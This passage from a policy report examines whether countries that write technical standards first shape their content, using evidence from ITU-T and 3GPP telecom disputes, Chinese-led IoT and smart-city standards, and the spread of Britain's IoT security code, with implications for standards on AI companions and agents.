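Some research on AI standards is consistent with this account. *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023) finds that experts from rival countries such as the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. We would expect this if ethical standards had a lower *c* and a higher *v*, although von Ingersleben-Seip's explanation also involves each organisation's membership. *Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) finds that standards for matters such as data interchange encourage companies to invest, while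 frameworks on privacy and society discourage investment. Investment is only a rough guide to what a country gains, but companies seem to gain less from common rules on privacy and society.

Keeping a national standard may also reduce a country's trade less than one might think. *Information Versus Product Adaptation* (2004) confirmed that shared standards help trade, but found that importing countries' own standards were not a barrier on average. In manufacturing they increased trade, perhaps because foreign companies can learn from a published standard what buyers in that market want.

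Several things could still raise *c*. A company that trains one model for all its markets saves money if every country accepts the same behaviour, and its customers may get the product sooner. How much it saves depends on how hard the behaviour is to vary. OpenAI already applies a different minimum age for trusted contacts in South Korea, which is presumably a simple setting. How warmly a companion talks, or how readily it contradicts its user, depends more on training, so a second version would need more training and new tests. Even that should cost far less than building a second model from scratch.

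Tests are expensive to repeat. American and European regulators use different crash-test dummies, as Büthe and Mattli note, so a carmaker selling in both markets has to run at least two sets of tests. If many countries accepted the results of one test for companion apps, companies would have a strong reason to design for it. Apps in all of those countries would then be judged by what the marking guide's writers considered a good answer. The first country to publish a usable test could therefore have more influence than the first to publish a rule.

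A ready-made text is useful to a government with few specialists, even if it gains nothing from matching other countries. Governments do borrow from one another on AI. The Asset's *Global cooperation on AI governance under way* notes, for instance, that Spain's thinking has much in common with that of Latin American governments. If copying saves a country *t* in drafting costs, it should copy whenever *t* is larger than *v*. But it can save nearly as much by copying most of the text and removing the clauses it dislikes, so templates should spread uncontroversial clauses better than controversial ones, unless nobody reads the text closely. The saving is probably also shrinking, because a language model can now produce a decent first draft in minutes.

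AI agents that deal with each other across borders are the case most like telephones. Suppose a Brazilian traveller's agent books a room from a Japanese hotel's agent. Both need the same understanding of when an offer is binding, when an agent must stop and ask its human, and what it must disclose about the person it acts for. Aviation has a similar need, and Hart describes how pilots and air traffic controllers from different countries use English and a standard list of terms. This is easier for some of them than for others. If the first widely used convention for agents required each one to reveal its user's verified identity, a country that valued anonymity might dislike the rule but still adopt it, because otherwise its citizens' agents could not do business abroad.

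## Evidence from telecommunications standards

Telecommunications is a good test of the priority premise. Companies and governments have fought over its standards for decades, and the committees record who proposed what and who ran the meetings. China had almost no role in these committees in 2000 but the largest role in some of them by 2020. If proposing first or holding many posts determines a standard's content, the effect should be visible here.

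### Who holds the posts

The change was greatest at ITU-T, the arm of the ITU that writes most of its standards. Its members work in study groups, which they divide into working parties. Teleanu (2021), in *The geopolitics of digital standards*, a report for the training organisation DiploFoundation, counted the groups' chairs, vice-chairs and rapporteurs in two study periods:

| | 2001–2004 | 2017–2020 |
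|---|---|---|
| China | 1 vice-chair, 3 rapporteurs | 25 chairs and vice-chairs, 89 rapporteurs |
| United States | 22 chairs and vice-chairs, 60 rapporteurs | 5 chairs and vice-chairs, 16 rapporteurs |
| South Korea | 11 roles in all | 56 roles in all |
| Britain | 36 roles in all | 11 roles in all |

China and the United States roughly swapped positions. South Korea's figures suggest that this was partly a wider shift towards Asia. Teleanu reports that Western companies had also cut back their work at ITU-T, which made room for Chinese ones. China's position was much weaker in the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, where in 2021 it held none of the 22 subcommittee secretariats and the United States held seven.

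Newer figures suggest that the number of senior ITU-T posts held by China has stopped growing. ITU's July 2024 list of nominations for 2025–2028 has 14 candidates from India, 12 from China, ten from Japan and six from the United States. Ten of the Chinese candidates stood for study group posts, compared with the 12 such posts China held in 2021. India received 11 leadership posts, up from seven in 2022, according to IANS's *WTSA-2024* (2024). But the nominations list leaves out working parties and rapporteurs, where China had most of its roles.

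The Government of China's *Innovation Drives Development, Cooperation Creates Prosperity* (2026), a brochure for its campaign to keep its seat on the ITU Council, says that 25 Chinese experts serve as chairs or vice-chairs across the whole ITU. Teleanu had counted 25 such posts in ITU-T alone. This may not mean the number of posts has fallen, because the brochure counts people, and one person can hold several posts.

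In 2019 Chinese companies sent the ITU 830 technical specifications on wired communications, more than Japan, the United States and South Korea combined, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*. Central and regional governments reportedly pay companies up to a million yuan a year for leading work on standards, and critics complain that some of these schemes reward proposals even if no one adopts them.

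A count of documents is a poor measure of what ends up in a standard, or of its value. By January 2020 Huawei had submitted more 5G contributions to 3GPP, and had more approved, than any other company. It also declared the most patents as essential to 5G. But when analysts weighted the declared patents by how likely each was to be essential, Ericsson came first and Huawei fifth.

### How someone becomes a chair

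A country that wanted to control a committee might try to install its own people as chairs. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, studied whether people get these posts because of their own record or their employer. They compared 3GPP, where everyone represents a member company, with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's main protocols and lets anyone take part as an individual. At 3GPP, working group members elect their chair, and candidates need a letter of support from their employer. At the IETF, senior officials called area directors appoint the chairs.

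The study covers 310,685 attendance records from meetings between 1994 and 2019. They include 43,209 people, of whom 1,286 had been chairs or vice-chairs. Large companies had more than their share of these posts. At 3GPP in 2014–2017, the 20 organisations that sent the most people to meetings supplied 52 per cent of attendees and 82 per cent of chairs. But the chairs were also more experienced. They had been to an average of 113 meetings at 3GPP, against 57 for all attendees, and had about three and a half times as many recent patents.

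To separate the two explanations, Baron and Kanevskaia compared each new appointee with the others who had attended in the previous year. At 3GPP, the advantage of working for a top company disappeared once they allowed for people's experience and patents and their employer's overall involvement in standards. At the IETF, employees of the five most active companies (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm) kept an advantage over people with similar records.

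The researchers then followed people who changed employers, to compare the same person's chances of becoming a chair at two companies. Huawei might hire someone because that person was about to become a chair, so the researchers looked separately at people whose employer changed only because one company bought or sold another. Working for a top company again seemed to help at the IETF, though the evidence from mergers was fairly weak. It made no clear difference at 3GPP.

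Oddly, employers matter more in the IETF, where people are supposed to participate as individuals, than in 3GPP. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that 3GPP's rules on balance may explain this. For instance, a group's chair and vice-chairs should come from different regions and different companies unless nobody else is available. The IETF has no such rule because it officially ignores whom people work for.

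These results make it unlikely that a government could fill 3GPP's chairs at will. Choosing chairs on merit slows down a company that wants to fill them, but it could still succeed by paying its engineers to attend for ten years or by hiring people who already have. Huawei seems to be doing both. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) reports that Huawei's staff attend more regularly than any other company's, and that it has recruited far more people with experience of standards bodies than any other company.

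In 2014–2017 the strategy had not yet produced many chairs who lived in China. Residents of China were 19 per cent of attendees at 3GPP and 8 per cent of chairs, while Europeans were 34 per cent of attendees and 59 per cent of chairs. Teleanu puts the Chinese share of 3GPP's leadership posts at 19 per cent in 2017 and 36 per cent in 2021. Teleanu's figures are higher partly because they are based on company rather than residence, and a Huawei engineer may well live in Germany or Canada.

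The study leaves out the ITU, where governments nominate the candidates and merit may count for less. It also covers only appointments, so it cannot show whether chairs favour their employers once in office. The research centre behind the study has taken money from Qualcomm and Intel, both of which have large interests in these organisations, though it is unclear which way that would bias the results.

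### Contests over patents and market share

The best-known dispute inside 3GPP was about error correction. A channel code adds redundant bits to a signal so that the receiver can correct transmission errors. 3G and 4G networks used turbo codes for most user data. For 5G, Qualcomm, Samsung and others wanted low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which date from the 1960s. Huawei wanted polar codes, a newer design by the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan that Huawei had spent years developing. At two meetings in October and November 2016, 3GPP chose LDPC codes for user data and polar codes for the control signals that manage the connection.

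Huawei got part of what it wanted, and the turbo codes already in use were not chosen for either role. Their early start was not decisive, even though every network operator already had equipment that used them. Each generation of mobile networks needs new radio equipment anyway, so the committee can start again roughly every ten years. A standard for chatbots could be reopened more often.

Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, supported LDPC codes at the first meeting in 2016 and polar codes at the second. Its first vote shows that Chinese companies did not automatically vote together at the time. In May 2018, Chinese internet users accused Lenovo of betraying Huawei and the country. Lenovo's founder published an open letter defending the company's honour, and Huawei publicly thanked Lenovo for supporting polar codes. The pressure came too late to change anything in 5G, but it probably made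 other Chinese companies more hesitant to vote independently.

There is some evidence of more direct pressure. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese participants in two telecom meetings had been told to vote for Huawei's proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), who recount the report in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, regard this as a blatant violation of the norms. In 3GPP, though, such a bloc could block a proposal more easily than pass one. The organisation tries to reach consensus, and if it votes, a proposal needs 71 per cent. Chinese members made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total in 2021. If everyone voted, they would need about twice their own number of votes from other members to pass a proposal, but only another 5 to 10 per cent of the membership to block one.

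Channel codes involve money and national pride, but hardly any values in the sense used here. A phone call sounds the same with either code, and nobody's privacy depends on the choice. The companies stood to gain patent royalties and a head start in making chips. Enough money could in principle have satisfied the losers, as with the owners of odd-sized shipping containers.

WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless networks, is harder to classify. Wi-Fi's original security was known to be weak. China published WAPI as a national standard in May 2003, about a year before IEEE finished its own fix, 802.11i, and announced that wireless equipment sold in China would have to use it. The government kept the encryption method secret and gave it only to a short list of Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of these companies, which were often their competitors,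 and show it their designs.

China was the first to publish its standard and the first to make it compulsory, but the standard still failed abroad. The United States objected that the rule was a trade barrier, and in April 2004 China agreed to postpone it indefinitely. China then took WAPI to ISO and IEC, whose national members rejected it in March 2006 and approved 802.11i. A later attempt also failed. By then, millions of Wi-Fi devices in use followed IEEE's standards, and their makers could add IEEE's repair far more easily than they could adopt a rival system.

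WAPI did better in China, where from about 2009 regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. The Chinese market was large enough that foreign manufacturers, including Apple, complied, but they did not make WAPI the normal way to connect on phones sold elsewhere.

Most of the quarrel over WAPI was about market access, and that conflict would have remained even if everyone had agreed about privacy. The secret cipher did raise a question of values, because users could not check who else might be able to read their traffic, and societies differ in how far they trust a government with that ability. China partly answered this objection by publishing the cipher in 2006.

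### A new internet protocol

In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked ITU-T's advisory group to consider designing a new set of protocols for future networks. Huawei called it New IP, after the Internet Protocol (IP), which gives devices addresses and carries data between them. According to Teleanu, its main ideas were addresses of variable length, data packets that carry "contracts" for the network to enforce, and many separate networks joined by gateways. The companies said existing protocols would not meet future needs for speed and security.

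Critics objected that New IP would not be compatible with the existing internet, that other groups were already working on many of the same problems, and that nobody had shown a new architecture was necessary. They also objected to the venue, because the IETF normally handles internet protocols. IETF members prefer to improve protocols piece by piece. Huawei presented New IP there too, and some participants might have taken up parts of it, but Huawei wanted to discuss the whole design.

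The objections about values concerned control. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses and domain names, warned that any router along the way could have seen exactly which user was doing what. Huawei admitted that it envisaged a "shut-off protocol", but said its purpose was to let a network under attack send the attacker's network a request to stop the traffic. Teleanu points out that internet providers can already identify users and cut them off, so New IP might have made existing powers easier to use and more automatic. Societies could disagree about whether that is a small change.

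The proposal failed. Huawei and others submitted it under a new name, as four questions for two study groups to work on, and the groups could not agree to accept them. Similar ideas kept appearing, including a "polymorphic network" at ITU-T in March 2021. A group at ETSI, the European telecom standards body, was working on another replacement for IP that would also have been incompatible with today's internet, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

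New IP is weaker evidence about the effects of writing standards first than its fame suggests, because nobody had yet drafted a standard. The Chinese companies were the first to propose the subject, but they could not get it onto the agenda. The case also shows how hard it is to separate values from commercial interests. Teleanu thinks the main benefit at stake was most likely a head start for Huawei in the market, which seems right, but a design chosen for that reason could still have made surveillance easier.

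### The face recognition proposal

In the same year, China Telecom, a state-owned operator, sent a smaller proposal to ITU-T Study Group 16, which dealt with multimedia. The proposed standard, *Requirements for Face Recognition Application in Visual Surveillance*, is closer to a behavioural standard because it set out what a system should be able to do to the people in front of its cameras.

The text began with examples of use. Police could search for suspects and confirm their identity, hotels and airports could check identity documents, and shops could recognise customers. A shopping centre could trace the movements of people who often appeared in certain places at certain times. The requirements followed from these examples. A system should extract facial features from pictures and video and store them in a searchable database. It should be able to compare one face with another, one face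 with a library, or every face in one library with every face in another. It should also recognise moving faces and accept images from different sources, such as mobile phones.

European countries were prominent among the critics. They pointed out that the software could detect sex, age, race and skin colour, which might lead to discrimination or to false accusations against members of some groups. The draft did not clearly forbid selling the biometric data or passing it on without consent. Some critics thought a legislature should decide when face recognition is lawful and that it was too early for a standard. Others thought ISO and IEC were better places for the work. A few suspected China Telecom of hiding the proposal in a multimedia group, though that group had worked on video surveillance for years.

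ITU-T was handling the draft under its alternative approval process, which is for technical texts. Several member states argued that face recognition had policy and regulatory implications, so the traditional process should apply. In that process, ITU first consults all member states, and a single state's opposition at the final meeting can normally block approval. The draft moved to the traditional process in June 2020. After more disputes in the working party, the group discontinued the project in April 2021.

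This case was clearly about values, because people could agree on how well the software worked and still disagree about whether a standard should make it easy to follow somebody round a shopping centre. Leaving out a rule on selling data was also a value choice. China Telecom presumably had commercial reasons for its proposal, but paying the objecting governments would not have been an acceptable answer to their objections.

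The case also suggests that holding leadership posts does not give a country control over standards. The Chinese chair of Study Group 16 was a Huawei employee, and *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* lists that position as influential. A Chinese company had also written the first draft, and China was stronger in this standards body than in any other, but the draft still failed once other governments decided to oppose it.

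### The surveillance standards that passed

Less controversial drafts did much better. Teleanu found 33 projects with "surveillance" in their titles on ITU-T's agenda during the same study period, most of them in Study Group 16. Editors from Chinese organisations, such as Huawei, China Mobile and the camera maker Dahua, led the work on them. By November 2021 ITU-T had approved 15 and discontinued two: the face recognition proposal and a project on links between video surveillance and videoconferencing.

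The remaining 16 were still under study, and nobody seems to have published a count of their outcomes. The approval rate was 88 per cent among the 17 projects with a result by then, but the final rate could be anywhere from 45 to 94 per cent, depending on those outcomes.

Some of the approved texts contain much of what the critics had disliked. One standard describes how a user could take a picture of a person and quickly search huge amounts of video for people with a similar face, clothing colour or build. Another lists identifying faces and number plates, tracking moving targets and raising an alarm as optional functions of a surveillance system. ITU-T adopted both in 2019, the same year that China Telecom made the proposal that later caused so much trouble.

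The two groups of texts are not quite equivalent. Nobody has to implement an option, and a sentence about face identification in a general standard on cameras is much less than a whole standard on face recognition. Some of the 15 may deal with harmless matters such as video formats. Still, the difference in outcome seems to have depended at least as much on the attention a draft received as on its content. The draft with "face recognition" in its title attracted newspaper coverage and diplomats, unlike one with "big data enhanced visual surveillance services" in its title.

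This is the best evidence from telecommunications that writing first can matter for values. It fits Büthe and Mattli's finding that ISO and IEC procedures favour people who are both early and unopposed. The evidence would be stronger if someone had compared the first drafts of the 15 standards with the final versions. Other delegations may have rewritten the drafts thoroughly, although this seems unlikely because hardly anyone else was following them.

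Not all of this is due to China. The joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology has adopted more than 100 standards on biometrics, and Teleanu expects that surveillance systems use or will use some of them. These standards may well raise some of the same privacy and discrimination problems. Engineers from many countries write standards that help surveillance when their customers want to buy it, and a committee whose subcommittees had no Chinese secretariats doesn't necessarily protect privacy better.

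### Capture or little effect

Many American writers have concluded that China is capturing the standards bodies. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, stresses that China places its citizens in influential posts and subsidises participation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening U.S. Engagement in International Standards Bodies* (2021) says that China coerces its companies into voting as a bloc. A monograph from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2021) predicted that Chinese leadership at the ITU would weaken privacy, security and free markets. American telecom regulators complain that Chinese organisations "have loaded up the voting" for their candidates and standards, according to 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker*.

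Sheehan and Feldgoise think this picture is mostly wrong and that Chinese attempts to manipulate standards are rare and largely unsuccessful. They looked at what 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, had told the US government's standards agency when it asked about Chinese influence. Only one described an instance of undue influence, and two more said that the concern existed. American standards professionals told them privately that Chinese participants usually followed the rules and that weak Chinese proposals failed quickly.

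Sheehan and Feldgoise also argue that anyone who wants to force through a bad standard must first get the committee to approve it and then get companies to use it. For example, the ITU accepted China's own 3G technology, TD-SCDMA, as one of several 3G standards in 2000, but hardly any large operator outside China ever used it. Sheehan and Feldgoise say that companies ignore many ITU-T standards, and that some have stopped taking part because so many proposals are poor.

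Two American sources from the same period support them. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA, 2022), a trade group, argues that fears about China underestimate how well consensus rules restrain any one participant. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) examined 39 standards bodies and found that the United States held at least half the votes in 11 of them, while China's share was far from disproportionate. The TIA has an obvious interest in keeping the government out of its committees, so its argument is slightly weaker evidence than the vote shares.

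Sheehan and Feldgoise make the stronger case on manipulation. The other side mostly describes China's inputs, such as posts, money and proposals, and gives few examples of standards that changed as a result. The cases above also suggest that determined opposition usually works. But 15 submissions is a small sample, and Sheehan and Feldgoise call their conclusion tentative and admit that companies may have kept quiet for fear of trouble in China.

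A bigger problem, if the question is about values, is that asking people whether they have seen cheating will not detect a country that shapes a standard within the rules when other members stay away. An industry association looking for manipulation would find nothing to report in the 15 surveillance standards, because Chinese companies proposed them, supplied the editors and got them approved under the normal rules. Sheehan and Feldgoise themselves say that whoever produces the early drafts often has an outsized effect on the final standard, and that Chinese subsidies give companies a head start.

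Their second test is also less reassuring for surveillance than for mobile networks. A phone company that dislikes an ITU-T standard can follow 3GPP instead, but a government buying its first camera network may have no specification of its own, and some developing countries adopt ITU standards as policy. Sheehan and Feldgoise explain that China could also get ITU-T to approve one of its domestic standards and then require it at home as an "international" one, which would help keep foreign competitors out without breaking trade rules.

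ITU's members have made it somewhat harder for one study group to take over a new subject. An Asian-led group that included China and South Korea had done much of the early research on the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), but at their 2024 assembly the members gave the coordination of metaverse standards to the central advisory group. The DNS Research Federation thinks this neutralises the influence of individual chairs. The assembly also merged Study Group 16 with another group to form Study Group 21, whose chair until 2028 is again from Huawei, according to ITU's *SG21*.

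Rules of this kind only help if somebody reads the drafts. The governments that stopped the face recognition proposal had officials who understood both the technology and the law, and they opposed it for many months. Examining all 33 surveillance projects as carefully would have required the same effort for each one, mostly on documents that no newspaper would mention.

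## Evidence from Internet of Things standards

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday objects that connect to the internet, such as doorbells, baby monitors and thermostats. China and Britain both wrote early standards for it, published within two months of each other in 2018. China led an international standard on the general design of connected systems, while Britain wrote a short national code on the security of household devices. Although the British code had no legal force, its text can be traced clause by clause into another country's law.

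### A "constitutional law" for connected devices

Work on the Chinese-led standard, ISO/IEC 30141, began in September 2013 under the Wuxi IoT Research Institute. China Daily's *ISO chooses China's IoT standards* (2018) reported that the United States, Britain, Japan and Sweden had competed with China for the final say. The institute's director, Liu Haitao, expected the industry to accept the result "like a 'constitutional law'". Liu complained that the internet rests on the seven layers of OSI, an older ISO model that Liu described as dominated by the United States and harmful to Chinese industry. The OSI example weakens Liu's prediction, because engineers still use the seven layers to describe networks but the internet runs on a rival set of protocols.

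ISO/IEC's *Internet of Things (IoT) — Reference Architecture* (2018) gives designers a common vocabulary and a standard way to divide up a system. It lists characteristics that a system may need, such as reliability and support for old equipment, and sorts the system's parts into six domains. In a smart heating system, the radiator would belong to the domain of physical things and the thermometer to the domain of sensing and control. The other four domains cover applications, operation and management, users, and the exchange of data with outside systems.

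The architecture standardises how engineers describe a system but gives little guidance on how the system should treat people. A doorbell company could presumably follow all of it and still decide for itself whether to give recordings to the police. The first edition does have sections on safety and protecting personal data, but these hardly suggest a distinctively Chinese view. It also has a section on unique identification, which helps a company maintain its devices and makes their owners easier to track. Including that section could be a value choice, though engineers in any country would want to tell one device from another.

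Tracing a choice to the Wuxi institute would require comparing its first proposal with the published text. China Daily describes a "fierce international battle" but doesn't mention any changes that other countries won. Those countries had plenty of time to win some, since drafting took nearly five years. Under today's rules, ISO and IEC would probably have cancelled a project that took so long to reach its final vote.

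ISO/IEC's *Internet of things (IoT)* (2024) replaced the first edition after six years. It lists three main changes: it follows a newer general standard for describing architectures, it is easier to use, and it supports reusable patterns for building systems. The table of contents suggests a more thorough rewrite. The six domains no longer appear in the headings, and systems are now described from six viewpoints, such as business and trustworthiness. A new annex includes a pattern from Industrie 4.0, Germany's programme for connected factories. Personal data had its own sections in the main text of the first edition but now has a heading only in an annex, though the trustworthiness part presumably covers it too. Even if being first gave the Wuxi institute control over the structure, other experts were able to replace that structure at the first revision.

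The standard did get some official support abroad. *The Connection of Everything*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, notes that the European Commission had committed to promoting the architecture. MERICS also found that Chinese organisations had proposed ten of the 18 IoT standards that ISO and IEC had adopted by late 2020. Like the counts of telecom proposals, this figure measures how active China was, not whose values the texts contain.

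### Smart cities

China was also first in smart-city standards, which deal with the computer systems cities use to run services. It proposed the subject to the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology in May 2013. The committee set up a study group that November and turned it into Working Group 11 two years later. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Smart Cities* (2026), every convenor and secretary of the working group has come from China. The group reports directly to the main committee, so it is not included in a count of subcommittee secretariats, of which China had none in 2021.

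One of the group's standards, ISO/IEC 30145-3, describes the layers of technology that a smart city needs. SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports that the series it belongs to builds on a Chinese national standard, GB/T 34678-2017, and that six of the ten international standards approved in this field by then drew on Chinese standards or experience. This is better evidence for the priority premise than ISO/IEC 30141, because a finished national standard preceded the international one. But SESEC was summarising an announcement by the Chinese institute that runs the group's secretariat, which had a strong incentive to stress China's part. Experts from Britain, Canada and Japan also worked on the series.

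Other countries have also pushed back a little. An American expert led a group that dealt with a request to retitle and restructure the 30145 project, and the working group is already revising the third part. During the pandemic years, a South Korean expert led a study of a possible standard on contact tracing, a more value-laden subject. Societies differ a good deal in how closely they would let a city track people during an epidemic. By August 2026, no such standard was among the 28 published, current and proposed items on the group's list. The end of the pandemic might explain its absence just as well as disagreement would.

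The list now includes early proposals on AI in cities, one about an "agentic-based city". China therefore already runs a committee where norms for AI in public places could come up.

### Thirteen guidelines from Britain

DCMS, the British department then responsible for digital policy, published a draft of the *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* in March 2018 and the final version that October, after consulting industry, consumer groups and academics. Most of the Code's 13 guidelines set a result and leave the method to the manufacturer. For example, owners should be able to delete their personal data easily before they sell a device, but manufacturers can choose how to make this possible. DCMS gave priority to the first three guidelines, on default passwords, reports of security flaws and software updates, because it expected them to do the most good in the short term.

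The European telecom standards body, ETSI, took up the text within four months. Its *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2019), technical specification TS 103 645, has the same 13 headings, slightly reworded, and repeats much of the Code's explanation. A full European standard, EN 303 645, followed in June 2020.

The wording of the ban on universal default passwords changed between the Code and the 2020 standard. Many devices used to arrive with "admin" as both username and password, so attackers could try that pair on every device they found. The Code required each device's password to be unique and not resettable to a shared factory password. ETSI's specification added two words to this requirement without changing its meaning. The 2020 standard, reproduced in StrictDoc's *ETSI EN 303 645*, then changed the rule. Britain and Australia made versions of the new rule compulsory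 through the UK government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) and the Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Security Standards for Smart Devices) Rules 2025* (2025).

| Text | Date | What the password must be | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice (DCMS) | October 2018 | Unique, with no reset to a shared factory password | |
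| TS 103 645 (ETSI) | February 2019 | The same | Two extra words, "shall" and "be" |
| EN 303 645 (StrictDoc) | June 2020 | Unique to the device or chosen by the user | The rule no longer covers the factory default state; unique passwords must resist automated attacks |
| British regulations (UK government) | In force April 2024 | Unique to the product or chosen by the user | Bans easily guessed patterns, such as "password1" and "password2" |
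| Australian rules (Australian Government) | In force March 2026 | The same | Almost nothing |

The important change came in 2020, when ETSI allowed devices to leave the factory with a shared password, provided that the password stops working once the owner has set up the device. The commentary *The teeth of the UK's IoT security legislation* calls this less than ideal but practical for companies that install many devices. Britain had written the stricter rule, but it put the looser one into its own law. It may have supported the change at ETSI, but either way the aim of the Code survived, though its exact wording lasted less than two years.

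Australia copied the British regulations closely. In its *Explanatory Statement* (2025), the Australian Government says that its standard "closely follows" the British one. Both texts use the judgement of a "skilled and experienced cryptographer" to decide whether a password is too easy to guess. The differences are mostly outside the password clause. Australia, for instance, exempts smartphones and makes companies keep their statements of compliance for five years, where Britain requires at least ten. The Australian draft also said ten, but the government shortened the period at companies' request.

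Australia's reasons fit the coordination game well, since it gained something from matching a larger market and had little to dislike in the text. According to the Australian Government's *Supplementary Explanatory Statement* (2025), companies and others that the government consulted supported international standards because Australia is "a small technology market" and separate rules might have put foreign manufacturers off. The government also refused requests for a longer transition period, partly because companies that sold devices in Britain already had to meet similar requirements.

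### Countries that use the standard without requiring it

ETSI's *Consumer IoT Security Road Map* lists schemes in Finland, Germany, Singapore, India, Britain and Australia that build on EN 303 645 or the specification before it. Most require much less than the list might suggest. Germany has a label for devices, and India has a code of practice. Finland also had a label but ended it in July 2025, according to a footnote in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025).

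Singapore's label has four levels. The lowest covers the three priorities from the British Code, the second adds the rest of ETSI's mandatory requirements, and the upper two involve laboratory tests. By October 2025 more than 800 products had a label. Singapore makes the label compulsory only for Wi-Fi routers, which currently need the lowest level and will need the second by the end of 2027, according to CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. The checklist for the label shows that a country can adopt the common text and still add to it. In a copy held by the Cyber Policy Portal, the checklist repeats ETSI's password rule word for word, then adds that a device must make its user choose a new password during set-up.

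Even Britain does not require the whole standard. Its law sets three requirements, and complying with the matching parts of EN 303 645 is one way to meet them. The law still refers to the 2020 edition, which ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024) has replaced.

Even the European Union has not made ETSI's EN 303 645, a European standard, the basis of its compulsory rules. ETSI says the standard is unsuitable for direct use under the EU's laws on radio equipment and cyber resilience. Radio equipment has a separate standard, CEN/CENELEC's *EN 18031-1:2024* (2024), which refers to ETSI's. China is developing its own label from national standards, according to Compliance & Risks' *Product Cybersecurity Regulations in 2026*, a guide from a compliance company. The United States also has its own guidance, and ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), an international standard on device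 labels, refers to both the American documents and ETSI's.

Some countries have connected their schemes through mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's label in place of its own checks. Since January 2026 Britain has treated any device with a Singaporean label as meeting its law. In return, a device that complies with British law can get Singapore's lowest label through a simpler application. Singapore and Japan began recognising each other's labels on 1 June 2026, as Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels* (2026) reports. Britain accepts the Japanese label too.

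A wider group, the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (2025), held its first meeting in October 2025 with eleven members. The UK government's *UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards, boosting growth and protecting consumers* names nine of them, including Germany, Japan and South Korea but not China or the United States. Each agreement makes the common requirements more attractive to the next country, because a manufacturer that meets them can sell in more places without repeating its tests. This network effect favours an early text, even where no law requires the standard.

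### Why the British text spread

The Code was easy to copy. It takes well under an hour to read, and a government that found 13 guidelines too many could adopt the first three. Because the guidelines mostly state the results to achieve, countries with different industries could use them without making manufacturers redesign their products. DCMS also promoted the Code abroad, with Japanese (*消費者向け IoT 製品のセキュリティに関する行動規範*) and Chinese versions.

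Hardly anyone disagreed with the content, which helped. *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services* (2018), a commentary that strongly supports the Code, says there is "nothing truly ground-breaking" in it. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, contributed to ETSI's version and praised it, according to Professional Security's *IoT standard*. Manufacturers might have disliked the cost, but nobody was going to defend default passwords like "admin" on principle. Australia's official assessment of its rules concluded that they raised no human rights issues.

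Britain also gained an advantage by taking a short list of minimum requirements to ETSI early, when other countries had no such list approved by a standards body. This mattered more than having the ideas first, as other organisations had already published plenty of advice. DCMS's *Mapping of IoT Security Recommendations, Guidance and Standards* (2018) shows how the Code relates to existing texts, and ETSI's specification cites earlier recommendations from the EU's cybersecurity agency and the mobile phone industry.

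California adopted a similar password rule in Senate Bill 327, which the governor signed two weeks before the final British Code came out. The bill requires either a password unique to each device or a feature that makes the user set up a new means of access, which is closer to ETSI's 2020 rule than the British Code was. The British draft had been public since March, so the two texts may not be fully independent. Still, the resemblance suggests that other countries would probably have banned default passwords without Britain, perhaps a few years later and in less uniform language. So although the Code is good evidence that an early text can spread, it is only weak evidence that the first writer's values spread with it.

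Britain has since taken AI security along the same route. It published a *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, and ETSI published a technical specification based on it, TS 104 223, that April. The route evidently still works, and quickly. But both documents are again about security, and few people object to preventing threats such as tampering with training data.

### Would it work for contested behaviour?

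Guideline 8 of the British Code came closest to a dispute about values, because it deals with personal data, on which societies disagree far more than they do about passwords. It sets no common rule but directs companies to follow whatever data protection law applies to them, which leaves the difficult choices to each country. Neither Britain nor Australia included it in the new device rules, though they may simply have thought that their existing privacy laws were enough, and DCMS had already given priority to other guidelines.

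The British and Australian rules on software updates similarly leave open how long a company should have to support a cheap camera. Reasonable people differ on this, since longer support makes devices safer but raises prices. The rules require a manufacturer to publish how long it will provide updates and not to shorten that period later, but they set no minimum.

Under another clause of the Code, a device that detects an unauthorised change to its software should alert the consumer or the administrator. DCMS thought that in a home where one person controls the thermostat's settings, the alert should go to that person, who can act on it. This was uncontroversial because the alert is about software. If a companion robot alerted whoever controls its settings to its user's state of mind, that could be a serious betrayal of the user.

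Stating outcomes would not remove that problem. Everyone can accept the outcome "no shared passwords," and a laboratory can check it. "Keep distressed users safe" is also easy to accept, but one country might take it to require a call to the user's family and another might take it to forbid one. Countries could easily adopt a standard that didn't specify whether to call, but it would settle very little. A standard that did specify this would lose the broad acceptability that made the British Code so easy to adopt.

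A country that tried to repeat Britain's success with connected devices, this time for AI companions, would also face more competition, since several governments, IEEE and the largest AI companies have already written norms. Mutual recognition would be harder too. Britain can accept a Singaporean label because both countries agree on what a password should do. A country that requires companion apps to phone the user's family would have little reason to accept a label from a country that forbids such calls.

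## Who writes China's AI and robot standards, and what they cover

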